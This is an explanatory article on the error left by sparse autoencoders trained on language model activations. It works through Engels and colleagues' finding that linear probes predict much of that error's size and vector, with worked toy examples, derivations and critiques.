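# Linearly Predictable Error in Sparse Autoencoders

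## Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions. Researchers train SAEs mainly on language models, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. The sum rarely matches the internal state exactly, and the difference is called the SAE error. Most earlier work treated this error as a score to minimize. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector itself and found that a linear function of the model's internal state predicts much of it.

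### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, x. In Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, x has 3,584 coordinates. SAE researchers often take x from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

A single coordinate of x often responds to several unrelated things. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, and the usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. The further x extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A standard SAE is built on two assumptions that this picture tends to conflate: that features add and scale as vectors do, and that each feature occupies a single dimension. Chris Olah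 separates the two in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He considers the first much deeper and allows that some features may need several dimensions.

A space of 3,584 dimensions has room for only 3,584 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly uses far more features than that. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes feature directions overlap. A measurement along one direction then also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is present, which is called interference. Sparsity limits interference because most features are absent from any given token.

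A linear readout is not enough to recover features from such a mixture. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two features are stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An SAE therefore has a nonlinear step at its centre.

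### How a sparse autoencoder works

The SAE has a dictionary of latents. Each latent has a direction and, on each token, a strength that is usually zero. The computation has three steps.

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation and multiplies the result by a matrix A, which has one row per latent. This gives every latent a score.
2. A selection rule sets most scores to zero. TopK keeps the k largest scores on each token. JumpReLU keeps every score above a learned threshold. The scores that survive are the strengths, z.
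3. The decoder multiplies each strength by its latent's direction, adds the results and puts the offset back.

In symbols, with D as the matrix whose columns are the latents' directions:

z = select(A(x − b)),  x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts A, D and b over a large sample of activations to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x. For a TopK SAE the main loss is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², because the selection rule already guarantees sparsity. Older SAEs zeroed only the negative scores, so their loss also needed a penalty on the sum of the strengths. That penalty makes the SAE sparse, but it also shrinks every strength toward zero, which makes the reconstruction too short. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, checked for shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for better strengths. The better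 strengths were larger on average for the older design but not for TopK SAEs.

The TopK selection rule uses the same number of latents on every token, however hard the token is, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal. The JumpReLU rule can vary the number from token to token.

An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary, which can run into the millions. Its L0 is the average number of latents active per token, typically tens or hundreds. Some latents die during training, meaning they stop firing, so width can overstate how many are in use. One SAE with 34 million latents had only 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues cut the share of dead latents to 7% in an SAE with 16 million, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error. This method relies on the error containing something a latent can learn.

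Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so much of the research relies on public collections. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B model. Shi and colleagues estimate that this suite took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) does the same for Llama-3.1-8B with 256 SAEs of a modified TopK design, at widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to the Gemma suite that covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Such suites are useful for studying error mainly because they can offer SAEs of several widths and sparsities on the same layer.

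### Measuring the error

The SAE error is the activation minus its reconstruction, e = x − x̂. It is a vector of the same dimension as the activation.

As a toy example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. The offset is zero, the encoder uses the same four directions as the decoder, and TopK keeps one latent per token. For the activation (3, 1), the four scores are 3, −3, 1 and −1. The SAE keeps the latent that scores 3 and reconstructs the activation as (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1).

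| Activation x | Active latent and strength | Reconstruction x̂ | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | right, 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 3) | up, 3 | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| (−3, −1) | left, 3 | (−3, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (1, −3) | down, 3 | (0, −3) | (1, 0) |

The width is 4 and the L0 is 1. Both the activations and the errors average to zero, so their variances are their average squared lengths, 10 and 1. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the activation. Here it is 1/10, so this SAE explains 90% of the variance.

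FVU measures the amount of error but not its content. An SAE that misses a hundred real features can have the same FVU as one that gets the strengths of known features slightly wrong.

### Linear regression and held-out R²

One way to look for content is to ask whether something else predicts the error. Linear regression finds the matrix B and constant c for which Bx + c comes closest, in average squared distance, to a target. R² measures how well it does:

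R² = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the target)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1. Always guessing the target's mean gives 0, and worse predictions give negative values. FVU is 1 minus the R² of the SAE's reconstruction as a prediction of the activation, provided the error averages to zero.

In the toy case, the regression finds the map from (x₁, x₂) to (0.1x₁ − 0.3x₂, 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂), which reproduces all four errors exactly, for an R² of 1. This fit is uninformative because the third and fourth tokens are the first two with their signs reversed, and a two-by-two matrix can always fit two independent points. The map fails on a fifth token with activation (2, 0), where it predicts an error of (0.2, 0.6) but the SAE's reconstruction is exact and the error is zero.

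Researchers therefore fit a regression on one set of tokens and compute R² on a separate, held-out set. Engels and colleagues fitted theirs on 150,000 activations and computed R² on another 97,000.

If the target is independent of the input, no map can predict it better than its mean does, so the best possible R² is 0. A fitted map does slightly worse on held-out data because its coefficients reflect chance correlations in the fitting data that do not recur. With independent examples, its R² falls below 0 by roughly the number of coefficients per target coordinate divided by the number of examples. For 3,584 coefficients and 150,000 examples, this gives a held-out R² near −0.02. Chance alone cannot produce a large positive R² at this sample size.

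The SAE error is a fixed function of the activation x, so a flexible enough predictor could reach an R² of 1 by imitating the SAE. Restricting the predictor to a linear map makes the test informative, because one fixed matrix must then predict the error for every token, without selecting which features are active. An R² above zero does not by itself prove that the SAE missed a feature, since the error is computed from the activation.

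Engels and colleagues compute R² for each coordinate of the error vector and average the results. Shi and colleagues caution that this average may differ from the share of total variance explained. For example, suppose an error has two coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the regression explains 20% of the variance in the first and 80% in the second. The average R² is 0.5, but the regression explains only 26% of the total variance.

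### A floor under the error

The error deserves attention because it is not clear that it is small or that wider dictionaries are steadily removing it. Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE. The model's loss on predicting text then matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. An older measure gives the same SAE a score of 98.2%, but it compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the activation to zero, which damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

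The same researchers trained SAEs of many widths and plotted the error against width n. A plain power law, in which each doubling of width cuts the error by the same percentage, fitted the points noticeably less well than a power law plus a constant:

error = αnᵝ + c, with β negative

The constant c extrapolates the trend over the widths that have been trained. If that trend held at every width, c would be a floor that no increase in width could get below. This result surprised Gao and colleagues, with good reason. With enough latents spread densely through the space, every activation would have a latent pointing almost exactly at it, and that latent alone could reconstruct it with nearly zero error. Such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation, but it shows that c cannot be a true limit at all widths.

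The size of the constant also depends on the set-up. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues' joint fit over width and k gives a constant of about 0.20 of the activation's variance for k = 32 and 0.16 for k = 512, so allowing more active latents lowers the constant but doesn't remove it. The conference version of the paper, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), also shows a curve of error against training compute, with a constant of only 0.09. The evidence that some constant is needed looks much stronger than the evidence for any particular value. Engels and colleagues later found that a curve with a constant term also fits the SAEs on Gemma 2 9B.

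Gao and colleagues' tentative explanation is that activations may be a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, the least structured of which may amount to random noise. A dictionary of directions compresses data only where the data are concentrated along some directions more than others, so widening the autoencoder should reduce the error on noise very slowly.

To test that last step, they trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions, about the same dimensionality as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell with SAE width at an exponent of about −0.04 on the Gaussian data and about −0.26 on the GPT-2 activations. Under a pure power law, doubling the width would cut the error by under 3% on noise and by about 16% on real activations. Over the range of widths in a typical experiment, a component that shrinks as slowly as the error on noise would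 be hard to tell from a constant.

The control shows that unstructured material would bend the curve as observed, but not that GPT-4's activations contain any. Anything else that a dictionary learns very slowly would also bend the curve, and Gao and colleagues say they do not fully understand where the constant comes from.

### The name "dark matter"

Very rare features are one such candidate, and the phrase "dark matter" originally referred to them in this field. Olah used it in July 2024, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, after the company had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features. The SAE had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. Yet Claude, the company's language model, could answer questions about individual street intersections there, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred streets, shops and parks. Olah inferred that the model has at least a hundred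 times more features than the SAE had found. Most would be so rare that dictionary learning might never resolve them, so their existence would have to be inferred, like that of dark matter in astronomy.

Engels and colleagues redefined "dark matter" as the unexplained variance in activations, whatever its source. This would include rare features, noise, and any mistakes the SAE makes on features it has already learned. Other researchers have since broadened the term. Shi and colleagues list separate uses for the share of influence in a diagram of the model's computation that passes through error terms, and for how often such diagrams give researchers a satisfying explanation. These quantities have different denominators, so knowing one is little help in estimating another.

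If the error consists mainly of rare features, as in Olah's account, wider dictionaries or more efficient training should keep uncovering them. If it is mainly unstructured noise, added width helps very little, and a sparse dictionary may be the wrong tool for that part of the activation. We cannot tell which account is right from the size of the error, because both are compatible with the same FVU and the same bend in the curve. We might be able to tell by checking whether the error vector is noise or has structure that can be predicted from the activation.

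## Predicting the size of the error

The simplest property of an error vector to predict is its length. An SAE reconstructs some tokens well and others badly, and Engels and colleagues tested whether a linear function of the activation can predict which tokens it reconstructs badly.

The paper's regression predicts the squared length of the error, ‖e‖², as a·x + c, where a is a vector and c is a constant. Researchers call such a fitted vector a linear probe. The prediction depends only on how far x extends along the probe's direction in activation space. Because the target is a single number, R² needs no averaging over coordinates here.

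### Models, text and split

The experiments cover 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope, trained on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope, trained on Llama 3.1 8B. To study width and L0, Engels and colleagues focused on layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, which have the most SAEs, and repeated the analysis at two other layers of each model. Llama Scope has only one L0 and two widths per layer, so they used it only to compare layers. For that comparison, they chose the SAEs with an L0 closest to 50.

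The text comes from the Pile, a large public collection of documents for training language models. Engels and colleagues ran 300 contexts of 1,024 tokens through each model. They dropped the first 200 positions of every context because Lieberum and colleagues had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The remaining 824 positions per context give about 247,000 activations. Engels and colleagues randomly split these into 150,000 for fitting and 97,000 for testing, and used the same split for the regression on the error vector.

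Ordinary overfitting is slight at this sample size, but the tokens were split at random, so tokens from the same context appear in both the training and test sets. A probe with thousands of dimensions could partly separate 300 documents by topic or style and predict each one's average error. That would raise the held-out R², but the gain would not carry over to new documents. Holding out whole contexts would be a stricter test.

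### How predictable the size is

The probe explains between 70% and 95% of the variance in squared error length. The paper's abstract reports over 90%, which is the upper end of this range.

Engels and colleagues give the range for every combination of model, layer, width and L0, but their comparison across layers suggests that it mainly describes the middle of the model. R² is low in the first few layers and climbs quickly to between about 0.8 and 0.95. It stays there for most of the model's depth, with a slight dip in the mid-to-late layers, then falls steeply in the last few.

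Error size is less predictable for wider and sparser SAEs, although at some layers R² is also lower for the SAEs with the highest L0.

A high R² would be less interesting if some obvious property of the token accounted for it. Engels and colleagues therefore tried four other predictors, using SAEs of about 131,000 latents and an L0 near 60 at each layer of Gemma 2 9B:

- **Token identity.** Some words might be hard to reconstruct wherever they occur.
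- **The number of active latents on the token.** More active latents might indicate a more complicated activation.
- **The length of the activation.** A longer vector might leave a longer error.
- **The model's loss on the token.** The SAE might do badly where the model itself does badly.

All four did much worse than the full activation, especially in later layers, except that token identity did better than the activation in the first few layers. Engels and colleagues relate this exception to earlier evidence that the first layers process each token largely by itself.

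The comparison shows that long vectors and unusual words don't fully explain the size of the error. It is somewhat uneven, though, because three of the baselines are single numbers while the activation has thousands of coordinates.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, repeated the regression on SAEs they had trained only on medical text. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the error sizes of these SAEs were less predictable than those of Gemma Scope SAEs, across widths and sparsity levels. Their SAEs also explained 15–20% more variance. They attribute these results to a single-domain dictionary having room for more of that domain's features, which leaves fewer in the error. This would fit the lower predictability if missing features make error size predictable, but predictability may also be lower because tokens from a single domain vary less in difficulty.

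### Why missing features would make the size predictable

Engels and colleagues show that, in an idealized case, ‖e‖² is exactly linear in x. This is not obvious, because a squared length is a sum of squares.

Suppose each feature in the activation has its own unit direction yᵢ, and all these directions are perpendicular. Each feature's strength wᵢ is 0 when the feature is absent and a fixed value sᵢ when it is present. Assume also that the SAE reproduces some features perfectly and misses the others.

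1. The error is the sum of the missing features that are present, each at its own strength. By Pythagoras, its squared length is the sum of their wᵢ².
2. A strength that can only be 0 or sᵢ satisfies wᵢ² = sᵢwᵢ. The square has become a multiple of the strength itself.
3. Because the directions are perpendicular, the dot product yᵢ·x recovers wᵢ exactly.

Putting these together, with the sums running over the missing features:

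‖e‖² = Σ wᵢ² = Σ sᵢwᵢ = Σ sᵢ(yᵢ·x) = a·x,  where a = Σ sᵢyᵢ

So the perfect probe is the sum of the missing feature directions, each weighted by the feature's strength.

Suppose three features lie along the three coordinate axes, with strengths 5, 3 and 2. The dictionary contains only the first, so the probe is a = (0, 3, 2).

| Activation x | Error e | Squared length of e | Prediction a·x |
|---|---|---|---|
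| (5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (5, 3, 2) | (0, 3, 2) | 13 | 13 |

Engels and colleagues do the calculation for features that occur independently of one another, but the equation holds on every token, regardless of how often the features occur or which ones occur together.

Perpendicular directions matter more. Suppose the directions of the second and third features overlap slightly, with a dot product of 0.1. When both features are present, the squared length is 9 + 4 + (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1) = 14.2. A linear function that gives 0 when neither is present, 9 for the second alone and 4 for the third alone must give 13 for the pair. This difference of 1.2 arises only on tokens where both features are present, so Engels and colleagues argue that a probe still works well if features are nearly perpendicular and seldom active together.

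### When strengths vary

Real features vary in strength rather than being just on or off. If the strength of the third feature doubles from 2 to 4, its squared length rises from 4 to 16, but the probe's prediction rises only from 4 to 8.

To see how much this costs, Engels and colleagues let each strength follow a Poisson distribution, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. For a mean of 1, they print a correlation of 6/√66 ≈ 0.73 between the probe's prediction and the true squared length. That figure is an arithmetic slip. The averages of w, w², w³ and w⁴ for this distribution are 1, 2, 5 and 15, which give:

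- variance of w: 2 − 1² = 1
- variance of w²: 15 − 2² = 11
- covariance of w and w²: 5 − 1 × 2 = 3

The correlation is therefore 3/√(1 × 11) ≈ 0.90. The paper's general formula gives the same value. At a mean of 1, its numerator is 6 and the two variances in its denominator are 11 and 4, so the correlation is 6/√44 ≈ 0.90. With independent, perpendicular features of equal mean, the correlation for the whole sum is the same as for one feature.

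The correction matters for the comparison with the data. R² is the square of the correlation, so the printed value would imply an R² of about 0.55, well below anything in the measured range of 0.70 to 0.95. The corrected value implies 9/11 ≈ 0.82, near the middle of it. For a general Poisson mean λ, the same calculation gives

R² = 1 − 2λ/(4λ² + 6λ + 1)

which never drops below 0.80 and approaches 1 when features are rare, because a rare Poisson feature is nearly always either 0 or 1.

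R² is lower for other distributions. It is 0.75 for rare features whose strengths, when present, follow an exponential distribution. It is zero if a strength is equally likely to be positive or negative, because a feature has the same squared length at +2 and −2, and no linear function can predict the same non-zero value for both while predicting zero when the feature is absent. The argument therefore relies on strengths never being negative, which is true in a standard SAE.

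The probe also cannot predict the size of Gaussian noise centred on zero, since every noise vector is as likely as its opposite. The result therefore bears on Gao and colleagues' suggestion that part of the activation may amount to random noise. If the error consisted only of such noise, in the same amount on every token, the probe would explain none of the variation in the error's size.

### A check on real latents

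The derivation can be tested on a vector whose features are known. Engels and colleagues used the reconstruction from a layer-20 Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 62. With the offset removed, this reconstruction is by construction a sparse sum of latent directions. They fitted a probe to predict this vector's squared length from the vector itself. The latents in such an SAE overlap slightly and fire at varying strengths, so neither of the derivation's idealizations holds exactly.

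If the theory still applies, the dot product of the probe with each latent's direction should roughly equal that latent's typical strength. Engels and colleagues plotted the two quantities against each other across latents and found them approximately equal.

The "typical strength" in the derivation is the average of w² divided by the average of w, which for an on/off feature equals its strength when present. In one place, the paper instead describes this weight as the feature's average strength, which would include tokens where the strength is zero. For a latent that fires on one token in a thousand, the two differ by a factor of a thousand. The plot correctly uses the average value when active.

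The check confirms that the probe behaves as predicted when a vector really is a sparse sum of non-negative features. It is weaker evidence about the error, whose composition is unknown. Engels and colleagues go further and argue that error sizes are predictable because the errors consist mostly of features the SAE has not yet learned. On this account, a wider SAE has less predictable error sizes because it misses fewer features, so dense structure and the SAE's own mistakes make up a larger share of the error.

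### Other reasons for a predictable size

The same algebra applies to features in the dictionary. Suppose the second and third features in the table had strengths of 6 and 4, and the SAE had latents for both but reproduced them at half strength. The errors would match those in the table, and the probe (0, 1.5, 1) would predict their squared lengths perfectly. A consistent error in the strength of learned features is therefore enough to make the size of the SAE's error predictable, even when no feature is missing.

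Another possibility is that the activation contains a single direction that tracks how hard a token is. The error could then be noise of any shape, as long as hard tokens had more of it. Some directions in Gemma 2 2B look like candidates. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and finds some at all depths of the model that track how far the token is from the start of the context. Dropping the first 200 positions reduces the influence of position but does not remove it, since positions 201 and 1,024 may still differ.

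They also found a pair of latents at layer 25 whose combined strength correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Removing the direction of one of these latents changed the entropy substantially.

The weak result for model loss does not rule out uncertainty as the explanation, because the loss on a token depends on which token comes next and is therefore a noisy measure of how uncertain the prediction was. The entropy of the prediction would be a better baseline. A stronger objection to this explanation is that the evidence for it comes from layer 25, which is close to the output, where error size is much less predictable than in the middle layers.

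There is some evidence that how hard a token is to reconstruct depends partly on the token itself, not just on the dictionary. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compares SAEs on attention layers with Lorsa, another sparse method, which predicts the output of attention heads from their input. On about 10,000 tokens in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the two methods' error lengths corresponded to some extent from token to token. Engels and colleagues found something similar between small and large SAEs on the same layer.

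The evidence from Lorsa is weak for two reasons. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is well above zero for any two lists of positive numbers, even unrelated ones. The two methods could also have large errors on the same tokens because they lack the same features.

Outliers can also make R² misleading, because squaring gives the largest errors disproportionate weight. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a few tokens have activations ten to a hundred times longer than any others. They make up fewer than one in a thousand tokens but account for essentially all of the squared reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15. A probe that only detected these tokens could therefore reach a high R².

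This probably doesn't explain the results on Gemma 2 9B. One of these outlier tokens always comes first in its sample, so Engels and colleagues removed it when they dropped the first 200 positions. If other such outliers dominated the remaining data, activation length alone should have predicted error size well, but it did much worse than the full activation.

### A predictable size does not imply a predictable vector

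Under all of these explanations, the length of the error can be predictable even when its direction is not. Suppose an activation has three coordinates (h, p, q), where h is 1 on hard tokens and 0 on easy ones, and p and q are each +1 or −1 at random. If the SAE's error is (0, 0, 2hpq), its squared length is 4 on hard tokens and 0 on easy ones. This is equal to 4h, so a linear probe can predict it perfectly.

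Unlike its size, the error vector cannot be predicted linearly from the activation, even though the activation determines it completely. On hard tokens, the vector's last coordinate is +2 when p and q have the same sign and −2 when they differ. Knowing only h, p or q doesn't help predict which it will be, and no weighted sum of the three correlates with it. The best linear prediction of the error vector is therefore zero on every token, with an R² of 0.

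The error vector can also be linearly predictable when its size is not. Suppose a dictionary leaves out one coordinate that is −2, 0 or +2 with equal probability. A linear map then predicts the error vector perfectly. But the squared length of the error is 4 when the coordinate is −2 or +2 and 0 when it is 0. No linear function fits these values better than a constant, so the R² for the squared length is 0.

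In the SAEs that Engels and colleagues measured, as L0 increases, the size of the error generally becomes more predictable and the error vector less predictable.

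## Predicting the error vector

The length of an error shows which tokens an SAE reconstructs badly, but not what the reconstructions lack. Engels and colleagues therefore ran a second regression on the same activations, with the whole error vector as the target:

e ≈ Bx + c

For Gemma 2 9B, B is a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix and c is a vector with 3,584 entries, for a total of about 12.8 million coefficients. Overfitting is still slight because least squares fits each coordinate of the error separately, using only 3,585 coefficients for each.

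### The linear and nonlinear parts

The regression splits the error on every token into two vectors:

- the linear part, ℓ = Bx + c
- the nonlinear part, n = e − ℓ

Least squares leaves n uncorrelated with every coordinate of x, so no other linear map could predict more of the error. It also leaves ℓ and n uncorrelated, and their variances therefore add up to the variance of e.

The nonlinear FVU is the variance of n divided by the variance of x. Equivalently, it is the FVU that remains after adding the linear part of the error to the SAE's reconstruction. (One version of the paper swaps the names of the two parts in its displayed definitions, though its appendix uses them as here.)

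The regression's R², averaged over coordinates, ranges from 0.15 to 0.72 across the SAEs, and from 0.30 to 0.72 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Even 0.15 is far above chance, but the error vector is harder to predict than its squared length.

According to the paper's abstract, "about half" of the error vector is predictable. Shi and colleagues call this an informal summary, and the results do vary widely. The estimate fits the middle of the layer-20 results and one SAE that Engels and colleagues used for several later experiments. That SAE has about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, and the linear and nonlinear parts of its error are about equal in size.

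Engels and colleagues infer from these results that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large subspaces, or sets of directions. If the SAE outputs nothing along a direction, its error there equals the activation's component in that direction, which a linear map predicts perfectly. But the error can also be predictable for other reasons, and a short calculation shows what they have in common.

### Where the nonlinear part comes from

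Write L[v] for the best linear prediction of a vector v from x, including the constant.

1. The best linear prediction of a difference is the difference of the best linear predictions. Since e = x − x̂, the linear part of the error is L[x] − L[x̂].
2. The activation predicts itself perfectly, so L[x] = x and the linear part is x − L[x̂].
3. Subtracting this from the error gives n = (x − x̂) − (x − L[x̂]).

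The two copies of x cancel, leaving

n = −(x̂ − L[x̂])

The nonlinear part of the error therefore equals the negative of the part of the SAE's output that is not linear in x. This holds exactly for any SAE and any data, including held-out tokens.

In a TopK or JumpReLU SAE, all of this nonlinearity comes from the selection rule, which activates different latents on different tokens. The encoder's scores are linear in x, the selected scores pass through unchanged, and the decoder is linear. If the same latents were active on every token, the SAE would be a linear map and n would be zero.

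A low nonlinear FVU therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is good. A perfect SAE has a nonlinear FVU of 0, but so does an SAE that outputs zero on every token, because its error is x, which can be predicted linearly from x with an R² of 1.

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives a less trivial example. It finds the directions along which data vary most, and truncated PCA keeps the top k and drops the rest. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) includes a derivation showing that a linear autoencoder learns to do the same thing. For data with a mean of zero, the reconstruction is Px, where P is a fixed matrix, so the error, x − Px, is linear in x. A linear regression on x therefore predicts the error with an R² of 1, whether the dropped directions contain a thousand features or only Gaussian noise.

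The identity also affects how to interpret a result on the medical SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the vector regression on these SAEs and found that their errors were less linearly predictable than those of Gemma Scope SAEs, and that their nonlinear FVU was higher. They conclude that the medical SAEs capture linear structure that the broad SAEs miss, leaving a nonlinear remainder that is smaller and harder to capture.

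The total error is smaller, but nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's variance, so a higher value means the nonlinear part of the error is larger relative to the activation. The higher value may only mean that the medical SAEs' output depends more on which latents are active. It doesn't necessarily mean that anything in the activation is hard to capture.

### A correlation that is partly built in

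Engels and colleagues tried to predict the nonlinear part of the error, n, from the SAE's reconstruction, x̂. A linear map from x̂ explained 50% of the variance of n, but they caution that this result may be misleading because n is computed from x̂.

The identity gives an idea of how misleading. Since n is −x̂ plus a linear function of x, and n is uncorrelated with x, the two vectors n and x̂ must be negatively correlated. Multiplying x̂ by one well-chosen constant already explains a share of n's variance equal to

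(variance of n) / (variance of x̂)

Engels and colleagues' fitted curve gives an FVU of about 0.31 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60. If half of that is nonlinear, n has about 0.16 of the activation's variance. x̂ should have about 0.69 of it, assuming the reconstruction and the error are uncorrelated overall. The guaranteed share is then a little over a fifth. The true guarantee is probably higher, because a full matrix can use the same built-in correlation separately in each direction.

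In another version of the paper, the stated predictor is the error e rather than the reconstruction. For an SAE whose linear and nonlinear error parts have equal variance, the 50% would then follow entirely from the fact that e includes n. The vector e/2 differs from n by (n − ℓ)/2, which has exactly half the variance of n.

### One missing feature

The simplest case in which the regression works as intended has one missing feature. Suppose its direction y has length 1 and is perpendicular to the directions of all the other features, which the SAE reproduces perfectly. On each token, the error is the missing feature at its current strength w. Because the directions are perpendicular, w = y·x, so

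e = (y·x)y = (yyᵀ)x

The matrix B is yyᵀ, the constant is zero and R² is 1. Unlike the argument for squared length, this one holds for any feature strength, including negative values.

For example, let the SAE have a latent for the direction (0.8, −0.6) but none for the perpendicular direction (0.6, 0.8). On a token where the learned feature has strength 10 and the missing one has strength 5, the activation is (11, −2) and the reconstruction is (8, −6). The error is (3, 4). The regression predicts

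(0.36 × 11 − 0.48 × 2, 0.48 × 11 − 0.64 × 2) = (3, 4)

The result extends to any number of missing features, which may overlap one another as long as they are all perpendicular to the learned ones. Engels and colleagues state this condition and also apply it to any dense component, meaning a part of the activation that is not a sum of a few feature directions. They argue that under this condition the nonlinear part of the error equals the error that the SAE makes on features it has learned, which they call introduced error.

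### Two features that share a dimension

Features in superposition cannot all be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues' example of two features stored in one dimension also shows what happens to the error when an SAE misses one of them. The features are independent and point in opposite directions. Each is present with probability p and has strength 1 when present, so the activation is x = f₁ − f₂.

Suppose the SAE outputs f₁ exactly and has no latent for f₂. Its error is then −f₂. The best linear prediction of this error is x/2 − p, and its R² is exactly 1/2 for every value of p. With p = 0.1, the four kinds of token look like this:

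| Features present | Activation x | Reconstruction x̂ | Error e | Linear part ℓ | Nonlinear part n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| first only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| second only | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| both | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The regression predicts an error of 0.4 on tokens where the SAE makes none, because a linear map that responds to the second feature at x = −1 must respond equally strongly, with the opposite sign, to the first feature at x = 1. The half of the error that the regression cannot predict comes from an ordinary feature with a fixed direction. This supports a warning from Shi and colleagues that the unpredicted error need not consist only of nonlinear feature structure. The example also contains no introduced error, since the SAE reproduces the first feature perfectly. Engels and colleagues allow for such cases by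 treating the unpredicted share as an upper bound on introduced error.

The last row is an idealization. A real SAE receives only x, which is 0 both when neither feature is present and when both are, so it must give the same output in the two cases. If that output is 0, R² rises to about 0.55 for p = 0.1 and 0.505 for p = 0.01.

This R² also depends on the two features having equal variance. If the missing feature had nine times the variance of the learned one, R² would be 0.9, because most of the variation in x would come from the missing feature. Adding more features to the same space would also change R².

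### Is the regression only undoing shrinkage?

An SAE that has learned every feature can also have a perfectly predictable error. If it reproduces every activation at 90% of its true length, the error is 0.1x and R² is 1. Shrinking an imperfect SAE's output by 10% also shrinks the nonlinear part of its error by 10%. This lowers the nonlinear FVU by 19%, so the SAE would seem better by this measure even though it had learned nothing new.

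Engels and colleagues considered whether B was only correcting for uniform shrinkage, because Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If it were, the predicted error would point the same way as x, and their cosine similarity would be close to 1. They found a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Only about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length therefore lies along x, so uniform shrinkage cannot be the main source of the linear part.

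A missing feature can produce the 10% gap without any shrinkage. In the example with one missing feature, the activation (11, −2) has a length of about 11.2 and the reconstruction (8, −6) has a length of 10, which is 11% shorter. The cosine between the error and the activation is 0.45. Both the 11% gap and the cosine are close to the measured values, but the SAE reproduces its one learned feature at full strength, and the reconstruction is shorter only because the other feature is missing.

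A better test for shrinkage is whether lengthening the reconstructions would bring them closer to the activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines a measure of this, the relative reconstruction bias γ. Multiplying all the reconstructions by 1/γ brings them as close to the activations as any single factor can, so γ is 1 for an unbiased SAE and below 1 for one that shrinks. In the example, γ is 1 because the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, so no rescaling can reduce it. O'Neill and colleagues found γ close to 1 for both their own SAEs and the Gemma Scope SAEs. Together with the cosine, these values are good evidence against uniform shrinkage.

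Neither test rules out shrinkage that differs by direction. Suppose the two directions are the same as before, but the SAE has latents for both features. On a token where the features have strengths 20 and 10, the SAE reproduces the first at full strength and the second at half strength. The error is again (3, 4), and its cosine with the activation is again 0.45. If the second latent always fires at half strength, B is 0.5yyᵀ and R² is 1, although no feature is missing.

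On that token, γ would be about 0.94, a bias small enough to be hard to notice. Even this bias could disappear if the SAE reproduced a third feature too strongly, because a single factor averages over all directions.

Some evidence suggests that strengths can be wrong without being too low on average. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats Gao and colleagues' search for better strengths. For an SAE trained with the older sparsity penalty, the better strengths were nearly a quarter higher on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. For a TopK SAE, the average strength did not change, but the search still reduced the error somewhat, so some strengths must have been too high and others too low.

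Only consistent errors of this kind would add to the linear part. One could check for them by fitting a separate correction factor for each latent and then repeating the vector regression on the remaining error.

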